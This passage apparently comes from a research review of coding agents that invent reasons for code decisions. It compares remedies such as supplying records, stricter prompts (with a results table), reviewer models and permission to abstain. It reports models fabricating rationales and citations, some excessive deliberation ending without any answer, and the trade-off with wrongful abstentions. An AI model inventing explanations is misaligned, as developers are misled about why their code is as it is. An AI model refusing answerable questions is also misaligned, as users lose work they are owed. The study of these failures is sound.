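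Models may also fill the gap with general knowledge from training. That is probably what happened when ChatGPT explained the 2010 change to Android. Mohammadi and colleagues isolated the effect of this knowledge by renaming parts of Pydantic, a well-known Python library for checking data, and giving the model the new names. When they renamed five items, the model used only the new name for 30% of them. When they renamed ten or more, this fell to 18%, and the model increasingly mixed old and new names in the same file. Knowledge from training can therefore override information the model has just been given, at least for names.

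However, models can produce arguments about a decision from general knowledge of software, without remembering the particular project. Zhou and colleagues used discussions that were too recent for their models to have seen, and the models still produced four to six arguments per decision.

The evidence suggests that models answer because they are under pressure to, and that they draw on general knowledge for what they say. This is an inference from related tasks. No experiment has varied these causes separately for questions about why code was written.

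### Remedies and their cost in wrongful abstentions

Giving an agent the missing information works very well when that information exists. Mohammadi and colleagues asked models to update a program to a new version of an invented library. Without the library's rules or source code, no model completed any of 154 tasks. When the prompt contained both, the model met at least nine of the 12 requirements in 299 of 300 trials. Access to a project's issues and pull requests should help in the same way when the reasons are recorded there, although nobody has measured how much it lowers the fabrication rate.

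Written records can also mislead agents. Mohammadi and colleagues built projects in which a written coding standard contradicted the existing code. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it required worse code. In a further test, they chose the better form for 33% of decisions when they had only the code to guide them, and for none when an outdated standard specified a different form. If agents trust written reasons as readily as written rules, one invented explanation in a commit message could mislead every agent that reads it.

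Stricter instructions offer a more promising tradeoff. Sun and colleagues first ran Argus on GPT-5.2 with the prompt they had developed for o4-mini, then with a version adapted for GPT-5.2, with instructions to label cautiously and look more closely at the code change. They did the same for Gemini 3 Flash, using a separate prompt.

| Model and prompt | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
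| o4-mini, own prompt | 164 | 155 | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.2, o4-mini's prompt | 164 | 224 | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.2, own prompt | 161 | 146 | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, o4-mini's prompt | 167 | 402 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, own prompt | 166 | 339 | 94.3% |

For GPT-5.2, the adapted prompt removed 78 wrong labels and three correct ones. The researchers suggest that stronger reasoning models may infer reasons that a sentence doesn't contain. With that prompt, though, GPT-5.2 produced slightly fewer wrong labels than o4-mini, so much of its initial disadvantage came from the prompt. Almost half of its labels were still wrong. The researchers don't report the most relevant figure, which is how often the stricter prompt stopped Argus from writing a need where none existed.

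Having a second model review the answer may catch errors but miss invented reasons. One of the five agents that Zhou and colleagues used reviewed the others' analysis, and the researchers partly credit it with reducing the share of misleading arguments from 3.2% to 1.6%. The share of arguments that matched people's stated reasons barely changed. We would expect this from a reviewer without access to those reasons, because it can reject an argument that makes no technical sense but can't tell whether a sensible one played any part in the decision.

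Nobody seems to have tested mandatory citations on why-questions about code. Argus comes closest, since it writes summaries only from sentences it has labeled and keeps a link to each source. It still produced a need for nine commits that had none, so a citation rule would have to require a sentence that links the reason to the change. Karan et al. showed their model examples of good answers, which raised its output's average similarity to the developers' own text from 0.828 to 0.847 but did not restore the missing reasons.

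Explicit permission to abstain reduced made-up citations in the study of fake references described earlier, and it would be easy to try with "why seven?" The main worry is that agents would also abstain when the reason is on record. They seem to have room for more caution, since Dasu and colleagues found only one wrongful refusal among 1,547 responses to solvable requests. But caution can cause other problems. On eight of the 91 solvable requests, MiniMax-M3, which invented the least, used up its entire text allowance deliberating and never gave an answer.

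Opus comes closest to showing that an agent can report missing information without refusing work it could do. It reported being blocked in all eight runs in which Mohammadi and colleagues had deleted every number. In a separate set of runs, it completed all of the work when the numbers were present and exactly half when half of them were missing. A missing number is much easier to notice than a missing reason, so these results don't show that Opus would abstain on "why seven?" They do make it a good first candidate for the test. Mixing questions whose reasons were recorded with questions whose reasons weren't would also show whether it abstains when it should answer.
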